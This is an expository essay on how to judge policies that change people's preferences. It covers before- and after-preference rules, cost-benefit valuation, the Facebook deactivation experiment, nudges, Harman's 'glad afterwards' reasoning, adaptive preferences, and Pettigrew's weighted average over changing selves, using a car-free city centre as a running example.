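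How often this happens with values is uncertain. If adults rarely change their minds for good, as Kiley and Vaisey found, most are unlikely to do so because of a forecast. But their results on gay marriage suggest that more people do so when an issue is prominent and political leaders change sides. The research on road charges mentioned earlier also gives the objection some support. It found that people are more favourable to charges they believe are inevitable, and announcing that residents will come to accept a policy may make it seem inevitable.

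A forecast can also come true because officials act on it, even if the public never hears of it. Rescher (1967), in *Value-Considerations in Public Policy Issues of the Year 2000*, set out to analyse probable and possible changes in values that future policymakers would have to implement, which partly treats a predicted change as something for policymakers to bring about. Suppose a council bans cars because it expects residents to love a car-free centre, and they come to love it by experiencing it. The opposite forecast could also have come true, because the council could have kept the cars in response. Forecasters can guard against this by publishing a prediction for each option, so that the council can see how far residents' future values depend on its decision.

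## Judging by the preferences held before or after the change

Suppose the council trusts a forecast that residents, who now score cars at 10 and a car-free centre at 6, would score them at 5 and 8 after some years of a ban. The simplest way to evaluate the ban is to use one set of preferences and ignore the other. Under the before-rule, the council bans cars only if residents prefer the ban at t. Under the after-rule, it bans them only if residents would prefer the ban at t+1, after the ban has changed their preferences. Each rule compares scores within a single row of the council's table, so it doesn't matter that the rows have no common unit.

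### What each rule gets right and wrong

Preferences held before the ban are the only ones the ban did not help produce, so a council that judges by them can't justify a plan by citing approval that the plan itself will create. They also belong to the people whose consent the council is seeking, and the council can measure them now, without a forecast.

The before-rule blocks changes that people would come to value. In Stockholm, support for the congestion charge doubled in six years. A city using the before-rule would have had to ignore any part of that rise that came from changed preferences. The rule most undervalues things people must live with for a while before they can care about them. It also leaves out future residents, who have no preferences at t.

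The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that before-preferences have been influenced too, by earlier laws. *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law* (Sunstein 1993) starts from Ronald Coase's theorem that, if bargaining costs nothing, pollution will end up at the same level whether the law gives factories a right to pollute or gives residents a right to clean air, because the two sides will trade to that level. This assumes that each side values the right equally whether or not it starts out with it, but people often value a thing more once it is theirs, as the students with coffee mugs did. Since every legal system has to give the right to somebody, nobody can find out what people would prefer if the law had not influenced them. Drivers who have always been able to use the city's streets will answer the council's survey as owners of that right. The same people might have asked for much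 less if cars had never been allowed in the centre.

The preferences held after the change belong to the people who will live with the result and know it from experience. If the change takes five years and the ban lasts fifty, residents will also hold these preferences for most of the ban. But judging by these preferences can justify any action that makes people approve of it. A government could indoctrinate its citizens and then cite their gratitude. More thorough indoctrination would also be judged more favorably, because fewer people would be left to object.

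If the council applies one of these rules repeatedly, it may never change its policy, or it may keep reversing it. Suppose that residents who had adapted to the ban would go back to scoring cars at 10 and the ban at 6 if the traffic returned. Under the before-rule, the council keeps whichever policy it already has. Under the after-rule, it bans cars because residents will come to like the ban, then allows cars again because residents will come to like them. With self-undermining changes, the before-rule produces the cycle instead, and the after-rule stops the council from ever acting, because the council foresees that residents will regret any change.

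### Which willingness to pay to count

When a policy changes what people would pay for its effects, cost-benefit analysts face a choice between the preferences held before the change and those held after it. Nearly all ignore this choice and assume preferences stay the same. Silverman (2025), in *The Biden Administration's Initiative to Modernize Regulatory Review*, argues that a recent attempt to reform the US government's use of cost-benefit analysis also failed to address this assumption.

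The legal scholar Gregory Crespi examined the alternatives, including Becker's approach of putting experience in the utility function and proposals by Sunstein and Bowles. He concluded that analysts should generally value a policy by what people would be willing to pay once it is in force. If people hold temporary preferences before their preferences settle, he argued, analysts should use those to value what happens while they last.

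An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose the average resident would now pay $40 a year to keep the cars. In the first year of a ban, she would still pay $30 to have them back. In the second year, she would pay nothing either way, and from the third year on she would pay $30 a year to keep them out. Leaving aside discounting, an analyst who values ten years of the ban by before-preferences gets $-10 \times 40 = -400$ dollars per resident. Crespi's method gives

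$$-30 + 0 + 8 \times 30 = 210 \text{ dollars.}$$

Money provides the common unit that the utility scores lacked only if a dollar matters as much to the resident after the change as before. A ban that made her care less about possessions might also change how much a dollar matters to her.

Crespi's rule is attractive because it values each year's effects by the preferences of the people who experience them that year. He pointed out that it matters especially for environmental policies and for policies meant to shape character and attitudes. The after-rule is also most dangerous in those cases, since a policy that succeeds in shaping people's character will be judged by the preferences it produced. Crespi acknowledged that analysts may need to modify the method where after-preferences are hard to estimate or where analysts may be biased, particularly when they evaluate a policy in advance.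 Anyone who already favours a policy can predict that people will come to like it, and nobody can check the prediction until the policy is in place.

### What Facebook is worth to its users

One large experiment measured what people would pay, or would have to be paid, before and after a change. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 American midterm elections and asked how much money each would need to deactivate their account for four weeks. The median answer was $100 and the mean was $180. The economists then randomly divided the people who had asked for less than $102, about three-fifths of the sample, into two groups. They paid one group $102 to deactivate and let the other carry on as usual.

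Those who deactivated Facebook spent less time online, watched more television alone and saw more of their family and friends. They knew less about the news but held less polarised political views and reported somewhat greater well-being. After the four weeks, they were free to return to their old habits, but they used Facebook much less than the comparison group and valued it less than before.

The usual way to estimate Facebook's benefit to its users is to multiply the mean payment by the number of users. With about 172 million Americans on Facebook, $180 each comes to roughly $31 billion for four weeks. If the people who have tried living without it are the better judges, this figure is too high, and it should be cut by about $3 billion for every 10 per cent by which their valuations are lower. Allcott and colleagues also conclude that traditional measures may overstate what consumers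 gain. The benefit is positive from either standpoint, because people who had been off Facebook still wanted payment to stay off. The adjustment assumes that heavy users, whom the experiment excluded because they asked for too much, would have reacted like the others.

The reason the valuations fell matters as much as the size of the fall. If people learned that life without Facebook was better than they had imagined, they corrected a belief, and the later valuation is better informed. If four weeks away weakened a habit, neither valuation is mistaken. The earlier one measures Facebook's value to people with the habit, and the later one measures its value to people who have partly lost it. The experiment randomised deactivation, so it shows that deactivation caused the fall, but not which explanation is right.

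If the habit explanation is right, Facebook would, oddly, count as more valuable under Crespi's rule when a government is deciding whether to admit it than when it is deciding whether to shut it down. The after-preferences following a shutdown are those of former users, who value Facebook less, while in a country that has just admitted it for the first time they are those of people who have formed the habit and value it more. Under the before-rule, the difference would be reversed.

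### Better off, as judged by themselves

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler faced the same difficulty in designing what they call nudges. A nudge steers people towards an option while leaving them free to choose another. Examples are a reminder, a warning label, or a default that applies unless a person opts out. Their 2008 book *Nudge* proposed that nudges should make people better off, as judged by themselves. They accept that this is mild paternalism, but they intend the test to limit it. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) compares a good nudge to a satellite navigation device, which has better information about the route than the driver but takes her where she has asked to go.

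The test works well when people know beforehand what they want. In Sunstein's examples, Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Edna has long meant to join her university's pension plan, and is pleased when the university enrols her automatically. Ted wants to stop smoking but can't, until graphic pictures on the packet put him off. All three approve of the nudge before and after, so nobody has to choose between their earlier and later preferences. Robert Sugden, an economist who criticises the test, accepts cases like Ted's but doubts that many people would admit to a self-control problem. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online, 70 per cent said they had one.

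Other people have no settled preference until the nudge gives them one. If Mary's default health plan is a cheap one with limited cover, she prefers that. If it is an expensive one with generous cover, she prefers that instead. Thomas is unsure about an operation, and he agrees with his doctor whether the doctor favors it or opposes it, because the doctor stresses what he would lose by deciding otherwise. Gretchen likes the heavy meals in her employer's cafeteria. When the employer moves the salads to the front, she eats salad and likes it just as much. Sunstein stipulates that she has no bias, so the new layout can't be correcting one.

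Sunstein concedes that the test can't be used to choose between Mary's plans, but thinks it still usefully limits what a designer can impose. If Gretchen had disliked the salad, for example, the nudge would have failed. The strength of this limit depends on how easily the designer can change people's tastes. Sunstein recognises that when the test is at its weakest, even the ending of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero finally loves Big Brother, would pass. Other critics object that counting approval given afterwards lets officials manipulate people and then ask for their assent.

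The difficulty is greater for bigger decisions. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, apply the test to transformative experiences such as becoming a parent. Suppose a government encourages people to have children. People may be glad of their choice whether or not they become parents. Paul and Sunstein conclude that the test has no definite answer in such cases. It gives final authority to the chooser's own judgement, but the policy influences which preferences the chooser will have when judging.

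Sunstein suggests two ways to break the tie. One is to investigate people's welfare directly, as the Facebook experiment did. People had wanted payment to give up Facebook, yet their well-being rose when they gave it up. But they also knew less about the news, and someone who thinks citizens should be well informed may not accept that a happiness questionnaire settles whether she is better off. Paul and Sunstein think measures of welfare might settle these cases, though they see a serious problem in comparing goods as different as a parent's life and a childless one.

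The other way is to see what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. An employer could remove the default and ask every new employee to choose a health plan. This would help with Mary, but not with the car-free city, because every street layout shapes what residents are used to. Richard Pettigrew would replace the test with one that takes account of what a person values both before and after the nudge.

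### Being glad afterwards

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that later approval of an action can be perfectly reasonable and still give no reason to act. So when the after-rule recommends something terrible, the person who later approves need not be brainwashed or misinformed. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) begins with an everyday example. Harman can spend the evening working on a paper or go to a film. She realises that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and concludes that she should work. This seems a good way to decide.

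Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby. She knows that motherhood would be easier later and that a child now would harm her education. But she knows that she would love the child and be glad he existed. By the same reasoning, she should conceive now. Harman gives a similar argument for parents who can choose whether their deaf baby will have a cochlear implant, a device that would let him hear and learn to speak. If they refuse it, he will grow up with friendships and interests shaped by deafness. They will love the man he becomes and won't wish that he had become somebody very different.

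Harman sets aside approval that rests on a mistake. A drug that made someone delighted with ruinous choices would produce unreasonable gladness, and so would an expedition that turned up misleading evidence of a great discovery. The mother and the parents, by contrast, understand their situation, and their attitude is reasonable.

To argue that someone should choose something now because she will later be glad of it, we seem to need a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person must prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later have a reasonable preference for it, and that she will then be no worse placed to know the facts or to judge what is valuable. Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs. If you know that tomorrow, with no loss of evidence or good sense, you will think rain likely at the weekend, you should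 think so today, because your later self is like an expert whose opinion you have heard in advance.

Harman argues that the analogy fails because beliefs always aim at the truth, and whether it rains on Saturday doesn't depend on who is asking or when. But preferences can reflect attachments, which change. At thirty, the young mother may admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child as much. She still reasonably prefers that this child exist, because she loves him. At fourteen, she doesn't yet love anyone in that way, so she has no such reason to conceive him, and the same preference would be unreasonable.

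Future gladness about a choice therefore supports making it only when the gladness is a sign that the choice is best in the ways the person should care about. Harman's gladness about her paper is such a sign, because she is pleased with the finished work and already had reason to want it finished.

The girl's reasoning works equally well in reverse. If she waits, she will love the child she has in her twenties and be glad she waited. Harman argues that this symmetry is not the reasoning's only fault, and that it does not make both choices reasonable. On her view, waiting would be so much better for the girl that conceiving now is unreasonable, however glad she would be. The same point counts against treating a self-endorsing change as harmless merely because the alternative would also have been self-endorsing.

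A stricter principle would require both that she would be glad if she acted and that she would regret it if she didn't. None of these cases refutes it, because in all of them the person would be glad either way. The car-free city with a constant baseline would not meet this requirement, since residents who kept their cars would be content. Harman leaves open whether the principle is true but thinks her cases give reason to doubt it. If gladness can come from an attachment that gives no reason to act beforehand, regret may be an equally poor guide.

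Harman's argument needs a standard of what is better that doesn't come from the preferences on either date. Most people would grant one for the fourteen-year-old, but Harman acknowledges that her view of the deaf baby is controversial. The residents of a city dispute what makes its streets better, and an economist who wanted to avoid paternalism would not want to decide that for them. The council can still use part of her diagnosis without such a standard, by asking people in other car-free cities why they approve. A man who met his wife at a café in the square has an excellent reason to be glad of the ban, but nobody had that reason when the council decided. If a woman says that her children sleep better, that is a reason residents could have weighed at t.

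### Wanting less because less is available

The usual fix for the after-rule is to count later approval only when the change came about in an acceptable way. The political theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known example of an unacceptable way in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour, so by his own preferences he then loses nothing by going without. Elster asked why anyone should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if those wants have shrunk to fit what the society provides. He called such wants adaptive preferences. Von Weizsäcker uses the same term for a broader leaning towards whatever a person is used to, which can include a taste for riches as well as resignation to poverty.

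Elster was troubled by wants that adjust to circumstances without a person's awareness, as the fox's did, driven by the discomfort of wanting what she can't have. He did not condemn deliberately shaping one's wants to fit one's possibilities, as the Stoics recommended. A runner who injures her knee and takes up chess may have done this very well. The two processes can look identical from outside, and the person herself may honestly misreport which one occurred.

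The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum examined the problem among people in severe deprivation. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but fewer than 3 per cent of the widows did, although widows in India tended to be among the most deprived in health and nutrition. Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. They then began to demand better.

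An evaluator who followed the before-rule would have found little for that programme to improve, because the women were already content. But deprivation may well have produced that contentment, so a test of how preferences came about must apply to before-preferences too. If the council examines only the attitudes that a ban would create, it overlooks how decades of traffic created the existing ones. Sunstein similarly argues that people may care little for clean air because they have never had much of it, which weakens the case for basing policy on their preferences.

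Sen and Nussbaum responded by judging how well people live partly by what they are able to do and be, such as staying healthy or taking part in public life. Nussbaum drew up a list of central capabilities that every society should secure. This approach avoids concluding that the widows are fine as they are. But the list is meant to correct what people happen to want, so it can't be justified simply by what they want. Accepting it therefore means giving up the economists' aim of judging only by the citizens' own standard. Alternatively, some of the widows may have wanted better health as much as anyone but seen no point in complaining, in which case the problem was what the survey could measure, not their preferences.

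### Can the change alter the tests?

Evaluators who don't want to rely on a list can test the change itself by asking whether the person would still approve of it if she were fully informed, whether she could reverse it, whether anyone manipulated her, and whether she wants to have the preferences she now has. But the change in her preferences may also change how she responds to these tests.

In the information test, the evaluator tells people everything relevant and sees whether they still approve. This exposes approval that rests on propaganda or ignorance, such as that of "safe cigarette" buyers who believed the product was harmless. It would miss Gretchen and Harman's young mother, who are not mistaken about anything.

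The test is a form of preference laundering, which assumes that a person has a stable ranking underneath her errors. Sugden and his colleagues doubt this picture of an inner rational agent whose choices are distorted by error. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, also argues that it conflicts with the findings of behavioural economics, since people often have no stable ranking for an evaluator to recover. If he is right, the order and wording of the facts may help to create the "informed" preference. Even when the facts are the same at both dates, the change may affect how people judge them. A resident who is told at t that deliveries take twenty minutes longer under the ban may consider the delay a serious drawback, but if she is told at t+1, she may barely notice it.

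**Reversibility.** Elster suggested that going back could help distinguish resignation from learning. If someone moves to the country, comes to prefer it and then prefers the city again as soon as she returns, she was only adapting to whatever she had. If she still prefers the country after trying both, her preference is more likely to rest on experience. The Facebook users passed a test of this kind, since many used Facebook less even though they were free to return.

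A preference that persists may also be the result of deep conditioning. A woman raised to expect little may refuse a better job when offered one, and her refusal shows only that her upbringing shaped what she wants. A way to reverse the change is worth keeping for people who come to want it, but the change may have removed that wish. Winston Smith, at the end of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would still love Big Brother even if he were free to leave. An evaluator who treats continued consent as proof that a change was acceptable is therefore still judging the change by the preferences held after it.

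An evaluator can check for the **absence of manipulation** by examining the method of influence rather than what people think of the result. Deception fails this test, as does any technique that bypasses a person's judgement. One useful check is whether the influence would still work if its author announced it. Luke knows why his doctor sends the messages and still takes his medicine. Thomas might hesitate if he learned that his doctor would have stressed the opposite losses to recommend the opposite treatment.

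This test is the hardest for a change in preferences to corrupt, because what officials did stays the same whatever people later want. But citizens who have grown used to hidden persuasion may stop objecting to it, so the council should decide at t which methods are acceptable and record its decision. The test also misses changes that nobody engineered, such as the fox's. A car ban works openly, by altering the streets, and it could still change what people want more than any advertising campaign. If every open method is acceptable, a government could close all the theatres, wait for people to lose interest in them, and pass the test.

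A **meta-preference** is a preference about which preferences to have, or about how they may change. Ted smokes but wishes he did not want to, so when the warning pictures on the packet help him stop, he has already endorsed the change. Some residents might likewise prefer to drive but wish they preferred to walk. Asking people about their meta-preferences is a promising way to respect their judgement without being bound by every current preference, because they can endorse a change in their preferences before it happens.

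A person may oppose a change in her preferences beforehand and welcome it afterward. In one of Harman's cases, a man doesn't mind being lazy and rather likes his tendency to defy authority. If he joined the Army Reserves, he would become disciplined and come to value discipline. He would then be pleased with his new preferences, though he doesn't want them now. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) makes the general point that a person's higher-order preferences, as well as her ordinary ones, may differ before and after a transformative experience.

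When meta-preferences stay the same, they can settle a conflict that ordinary preferences can't. If residents at both t and t+1 would rather be people who enjoy walking, and accept a ban as a way of becoming so, they endorse the ban from both standpoints, despite the reversal from 10 and 6 to 5 and 8. If they reject such a change at both times, they oppose the ban from both standpoints. But if they object at t to having a council remake their tastes, and at t+1 are grateful that it did, the council must again decide which date's meta-preferences to use. Using the earlier ones can block changes that people would come to value, as the before-rule can. Using the later ones has the same problem as the after-rule, because the ban may have produced the gratitude.

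The evaluator could ask about preferences over meta-preferences, but those might change too, and few people have any. If the person's earlier and later selves still disagree at every level she can measure, she must either favour one or find a way to give weight to both.

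## Combining the preferences of earlier and later selves

If neither the earlier nor the later preferences should settle the matter alone, an evaluator can try to combine them. The most detailed proposal is Pettigrew's, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He had spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might well change what he valued. He suggests that someone in this position should think of herself as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. In a later essay, he adds that the present self has the power to decide for the group, but only until the next self takes over.

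### A weighted average of utilities

The members of a group can disagree about facts as well as values, and Pettigrew treats the two differently. On questions of fact, the person uses her present beliefs. If she is rational, these already take account of what her earlier selves learned and what her later selves are likely to find out. Nobody in the group can complain, since they all want the decision to rest on the truth. But they could complain if she used only her own values, so she takes a weighted average of the selves' utilities:

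$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a) \sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\,U_{s,i}(a).$$

Here $s$ is one way things might turn out, including how her values would develop, and $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability she now assigns to $s$ if she picks option $a$. $U_{s,i}(a)$ is how much her self at time $i$ would value that outcome, and $\alpha_{s,i}$ is the weight given to that self's valuation. The weights within each $s$ add up to 1. She picks the option with the highest $V$.

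Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can join the police or become a conservation officer. She currently scores police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and will then score police work at 10 and conservation at 1. If she takes the conservation job, her values will stay as they are. Suppose she gives her past selves no weight, her present self a weight of $\alpha$ and her future self the rest. Conservation scores 5 whatever $\alpha$ is, and police work scores $3\alpha + 10(1 - \alpha) = 10 - 7\alpha$. She should join the police if $\alpha$ is below 5/7 and take the conservation job if it is above.

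### Why average utilities?

Pettigrew could instead have combined the selves' rankings, as an election combines voters' rankings of candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet three conditions at once. The first is that if every voter prefers one option to another, the group must prefer it too. The second is that no single voter always gets her way. The third is that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.

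Pettigrew would give up the third condition, because where people place other options can be a clue to how strongly they feel about these two. His main complaint is that rankings leave out this strength. He compares two groups of three voters:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Option *a* | 10, 4, 7 (average 7) | 5, 1, 6 (average 4) |
| Option *b* | 1, 5, 3 (average 3) | 4, 10, 4 (average 6) |

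In both groups, the first and third voters prefer *a* and the second prefers *b*. Any method that uses only rankings must therefore give both groups the same result, even though *a* has the higher average in the first group and *b* has the higher average in the second. The problem is worse for the council, where one earlier and one later standpoint disagree about two options, so rankings alone would produce a tie.

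He argues for averaging over other ways of merging scores on the grounds that a compromise should be no further from the members' views than it has to be. Suppose we reconciled the residents' earlier scores (10 for cars, 6 for the car-free centre) with their later ones (5 and 8) by scoring cars at 7 and the car-free centre at 6. If we plot the scores as points on a graph, this compromise is 3 units from the earlier scores and about 2.8 from the later ones. The equal average, 7.5 and 7, is about 2.7 units from each, so it is closer to both. In general, weighted averages are the only compromises that can't be replaced by another that is closer to every member's scores.

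This argument depends on using straight-line distance to measure disagreement, which Pettigrew defends with five conditions he thinks a good measure should meet. He also acknowledges that every known method of combining judgements lacks some attractive feature, so showing that only averaging has this particular feature isn't enough to justify averaging. The argument also doesn't favour any particular weights.

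### Three choices behind the city's result

Let $w$ be the weight given to the residents' later selves, and $1 - w$ the weight given to their earlier selves. If both selves judge both options, cars score $10(1 - w) + 5w = 10 - 5w$ and the car-free centre scores $6(1 - w) + 8w = 6 + 2w$. The car-free centre scores higher if $w$ is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Method | Cars | Car-free centre | Car-free centre wins if |
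|---|---|---|---|
| Both selves judge both options | $10 - 5w$ | $6 + 2w$ | $w > 4/7$ |
| The same, with the later scores doubled | $10$ | $6 + 10w$ | $w > 0.4$ |
| Only selves who would exist under an option judge it | $10$ | $6 + 2w$ | never |

The unit of the later scores is arbitrary, but doubling them lowers the threshold to 0.4. At equal weights, cars score higher on the original scale, 7.5 to 7, but lower on the doubled one, 10 to 11.

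In the last row, the council counts only selves who would exist under the option being scored. If the cars stay, nobody adapts to a car-free centre, so nobody scores cars at 5. With a constant baseline, every self who lives with the cars scores them at 10. The car-free centre scores at most 8, even if all the weight goes to the later self, so the cars win whatever the weights. If the baseline instead changed, so that residents who kept their cars gradually tired of them and came to score them at 7, cars would score $10 - 3w$ and the car-free centre would win with $w$ above 0.8.

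A council that wants to average therefore has to choose the weights, a way of comparing the selves' scales, and which selves to count. Pettigrew's formula scores each outcome using only the selves who exist in it, so it leaves out the score of 1 that Aneri would give conservation work if she were a police officer. He also proposes a method for comparing scales. He offers some advice on choosing weights but leaves a lot open.

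### Putting two selves on one scale

Economists face the same problem when they add up the utilities of different people. John Harsanyi's solution was to have someone who knows both people well imagine being each of them. If she can say whether she would rather be Ben with a new job or Camille with a new house, her preferences put their utilities on one scale. A person might likewise compare being her present self in one outcome with being her future self in another. But Pettigrew notes that this is hardest in the cases that matter most, such as becoming a parent. Paul's central claim about transformative experience is that someone without children can't imagine having the outlook of the parent she might become.

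Another rule scores everyone's worst outcome 0 and their best 1. If the two city centres were the only possible outcomes, the earlier self would give the centre with cars a 1 and the car-free centre a 0, the later self would do the reverse, and the rule would favour the preference of whichever self had more weight. Pettigrew objects with the case of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible ways for life to go. Each new horror becomes the outcome scored 0, which raises the other scores, so the rule implies that Michael values lemon ice cream more because he has thought of a new form of torture.

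A third approach is to look for things whose value has not changed. Aneri may say that joining the police has not affected how much she likes chocolate or vanilla ice cream. But utilities are assigned to whole outcomes, and eating chocolate ice cream as a police officer is part of a life that she has come to value more. At most, the difference in value between having chocolate and having vanilla has stayed the same, which fixes the unit of her later scale but not its zero.

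The choice of zero makes no difference if the same selves judge every option. Suppose we add 4 to both of the residents' later scores, so that cars get 9 and the car-free centre 12. If both selves judge both options, each total rises by $4w$ and the threshold is still 4/7. But if we count only the selves who would exist under each option, cars still score 10, because the adapted residents never judge them, while the car-free centre now scores $6 + 6w$. The car-free centre then wins if $w$ is above 2/3, whereas it could not win at any $w$ before we added the 4. Pettigrew counts different selves for different options, so he has the harder task of fixing the zero as well as the unit.

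His solution is to have the person compare how much her valuation of one outcome has changed over time with how much more she valued one outcome than another at a single date. Suppose a resident who has adapted to the car-free centre judges that her liking for it has grown by as much as she used to prefer a coin toss between cars and no cars to a guaranteed ban. She would have scored the coin toss at 8 and the ban at 6, so her liking has grown by 2, and she now scores the car-free centre at 8 on her old scale. A similar judgement about the cars would fix her later score for them, and the two scores together determine the zero and the unit of her later scale.

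Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to ask people for such comparisons, since they don't have to sense the absolute strength of a desire. But voters in Stockholm misremembered within a year or so how their opinion of the congestion charge had changed, and this method requires people to report more than the direction of a change. The council would also need the answers before anyone in the city had adapted, so it would have to get them from people elsewhere.

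Paul hints in places at a deeper difficulty, that before the choice there may be no fact about how much a person values parenthood. The average would then be missing a term. Pettigrew is sceptical because a utility can be determined even when it is unknown. If utility measured the pleasure a person would feel, for example, the amount could be settled long before anyone could know it.

### How much weight should each self have?

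Pettigrew thinks that a person has something like a moral duty to her other selves. She must give some weight to her future selves because her decision affects them, though she may favour her present self a little. According to Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew also thinks she should give more weight to selves whose outlook is closer to her present one, and that past selves deserve weight if she is now benefiting from sacrifices they made. He develops the idea of favouring similar selves from the philosopher Derek Parfit's work on psychological connectedness, the ties of memory, values and character between a person at different times.

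Pettigrew's case of Blandine illustrates how past preferences might matter to a present choice. For years she wanted to play in a band, but she has lost interest in music and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join their band and a university offers her a place. Her old wish doesn't count merely because she held it for a long time. But if her younger self had given up evenings and holidays to pass the exams that earned her the place, she might owe that self some consideration.

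Burri objects that a theory with such flexible weights gives little guidance. In her example, Fernando's pension scheme offers to commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He likes the idea now, but knows that by retirement he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. The formula can favour either choice, depending on how much weight he gives his present and later selves. Under Pettigrew's advice about closeness, he should sign, since his present values are closest to him. But Burri also imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity when she retires. Under the same advice, she should commit to the portraits, although it seems at least reasonable for her to give more weight to her later, more generous self.

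As Burri points out, Pettigrew could give extra weight to morally better preferences, but then the guidance would come from a moral judgement that his theory doesn't supply. Economists who want to judge a policy only by the citizens' own standard could not accept that addition. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better. Pettigrew's theory gives more guidance in some cases than in Fernando's. In the city, counting only the selves who would exist under each option favours the cars at every possible weight, if the scores are on one scale and the baseline is constant.

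Weighting by closeness also makes it harder for people to become who they want to be. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness in everything and sees no value in joking around, but he wishes he cared a little more for frivolity, as his friend Gail does. If he spends more time with her, he will. Weighting by closeness gives the self he hopes to become less weight than his present self. Pettigrew rejects using such higher-order preferences to solve the whole problem, but David Strohmaier suggests in his 2021 review in *The Philosophical Quarterly* that they deserve more than the three pages Pettigrew gives them, especially since they reappear later in the book.

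A council has reasons for weighting the selves that an individual may not have. If residents adapt within five years and the ban lasts fifty, the council might weight each self by how long it lives with the result, giving the later self a weight of $w = 0.9$. If both selves judge both options, the car-free centre would win by 7.8 to 5.5. If the council weighted the selves by closeness instead, $w$ would probably be below one half and the cars would win.

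### Is the advice stable?

If people always favour the self who is deciding, the weights they give their earlier and later selves change as time passes. Suppose Fernando pays a small fee to commit his pension to charity, and the scheme will release him for another fee. At retirement, his values have changed and he pays to get out. Each payment seemed right to him when he made it, but he ends up two fees poorer than if he had never signed. Arif Ahmed raised an objection of this kind to Parfit's view that people may care less about future selves to whom they have weaker ties. Pettigrew replies that being open to exploitation does not make a person irrational. Fernando could protect himself by using the same weights at both dates, but then he would have to stop favouring his present self.

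The result can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes, a more technical problem that Pettigrew takes from the philosopher Matthias Hild. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. At every date, he would value being her parent at 2 and remaining childless at 1, so the average favours adoption. But suppose his values depend on his evidence about her. When he thinks she is probably an introvert, he values raising an introvert at 6 and an extrovert at −10. When he thinks she is probably an extrovert, these values are reversed. If we describe the outcomes by what Sophie is really like, the selves who guessed wrong contribute scores of −10. With three dates, equal weights and the probabilities Pettigrew assigns, adoption then averages 0, which is less than the 1 for remaining childless.

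He answers that the description must be detailed enough to include everything that any of the person's selves will ever care about, because adding more detail beyond that no longer changes the scores. This settles in principle which description to use, but a council would have to list considerations that its residents do not yet care about, such as objections that nobody thinks of until the streets have changed.

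### Bykvist's alternative

In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) asks what a person ought to do for her own good when her choice will shape her preferences. He concludes that it doesn't matter how she would have felt about a life if she had never led it. In a 2010 article, *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?*, he draws the same conclusion about how good a life is for someone. Pettigrew took his title partly from the 2006 article, which he says comes closest to his own project.

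This helps with choices that a person would regret either way, such as the decision about marriage in Bykvist's earlier example. The woman would score one life at −2 while leading it and the other at 6, and on Bykvist's view her scores for the life she doesn't lead don't count. She should therefore choose the life she would like over the one she would dislike, even though she would think the alternative better whichever she chose.

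She can compare the two scores without a common unit because one is negative and the other positive, provided that being for something, against it or neutral means the same in both lives. In the city, residents would favour whichever centre they lived in, so both scores would be positive, and the council would still have to know whether a 10 for the centre with cars reflects a stronger preference than an 8 for the car-free centre.

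Bykvist and Pettigrew agree that the rating of 5 that adapted residents would give to cars should not count if the cars stay. They differ most over attitudes unrelated to a person's own good. Bykvist is asking about prudence, while Pettigrew wants a rule for choosing, and his formula includes whatever a person cares about, such as Fernando's wish to help strangers. Pettigrew also worries about any theory on which people should change their values whenever the new ones would be better satisfied. Giving the present self some weight reduces that risk, because her objection still counts in the average however satisfied her later self is.

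### A test for nudges

Paul and Sunstein found that Thaler and Sunstein's test for nudges has no definite answer if the nudge changes the preferences of the person judging it. In *Nudging for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew imagines a government that nudges a man who would rather stay childless into adopting. Once he loves the child, he will approve of the nudge, perhaps even if the government used subliminal messages or emotional blackmail.

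The natural fix is to require that the person approve of the nudge both before and after it. This protects the reluctant father, but Pettigrew describes a case in which it goes wrong. The numbers here are invented to fit that case. A woman scores parenthood at 10 and a childless life at 9, and she will keep those scores if she stays childless. If she becomes a parent, she will score parenthood at 3 and a childless life at 1. She prefers parenthood both before and after, so the nudge meets the requirement. Yet it moves her from a life she would value at 9 to one she will value at 3.

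Pettigrew's essay ends without a better test, but he returned to the problem in a 2023 *Synthese* article, drawing on his weighted average. A nudge would pass a test based on this average only if it steered a person to the option with the higher average. With weight $w$ on the later self, parenthood scores $10 - 7w$ for this woman and a childless life scores 9, so the nudge toward parenthood fails if $w$ is above 1/7.

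For the reluctant father, the result depends more on the later self's weight, $w$. If he scores a childless life at 8 and parenthood at 4, but would score parenthood at 10 as a father, adopting averages $4 + 6w$ and beats staying childless if $w$ is above 2/3. A government that chose his weights could therefore justify a nudge he objects to. If it asks him for the weights beforehand, he can block the nudge by giving his later self very little weight. An average of outcomes is also the same whether the government used a reminder or blackmail, so officials would need a separate rule about methods.

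### Acting only when every self agrees

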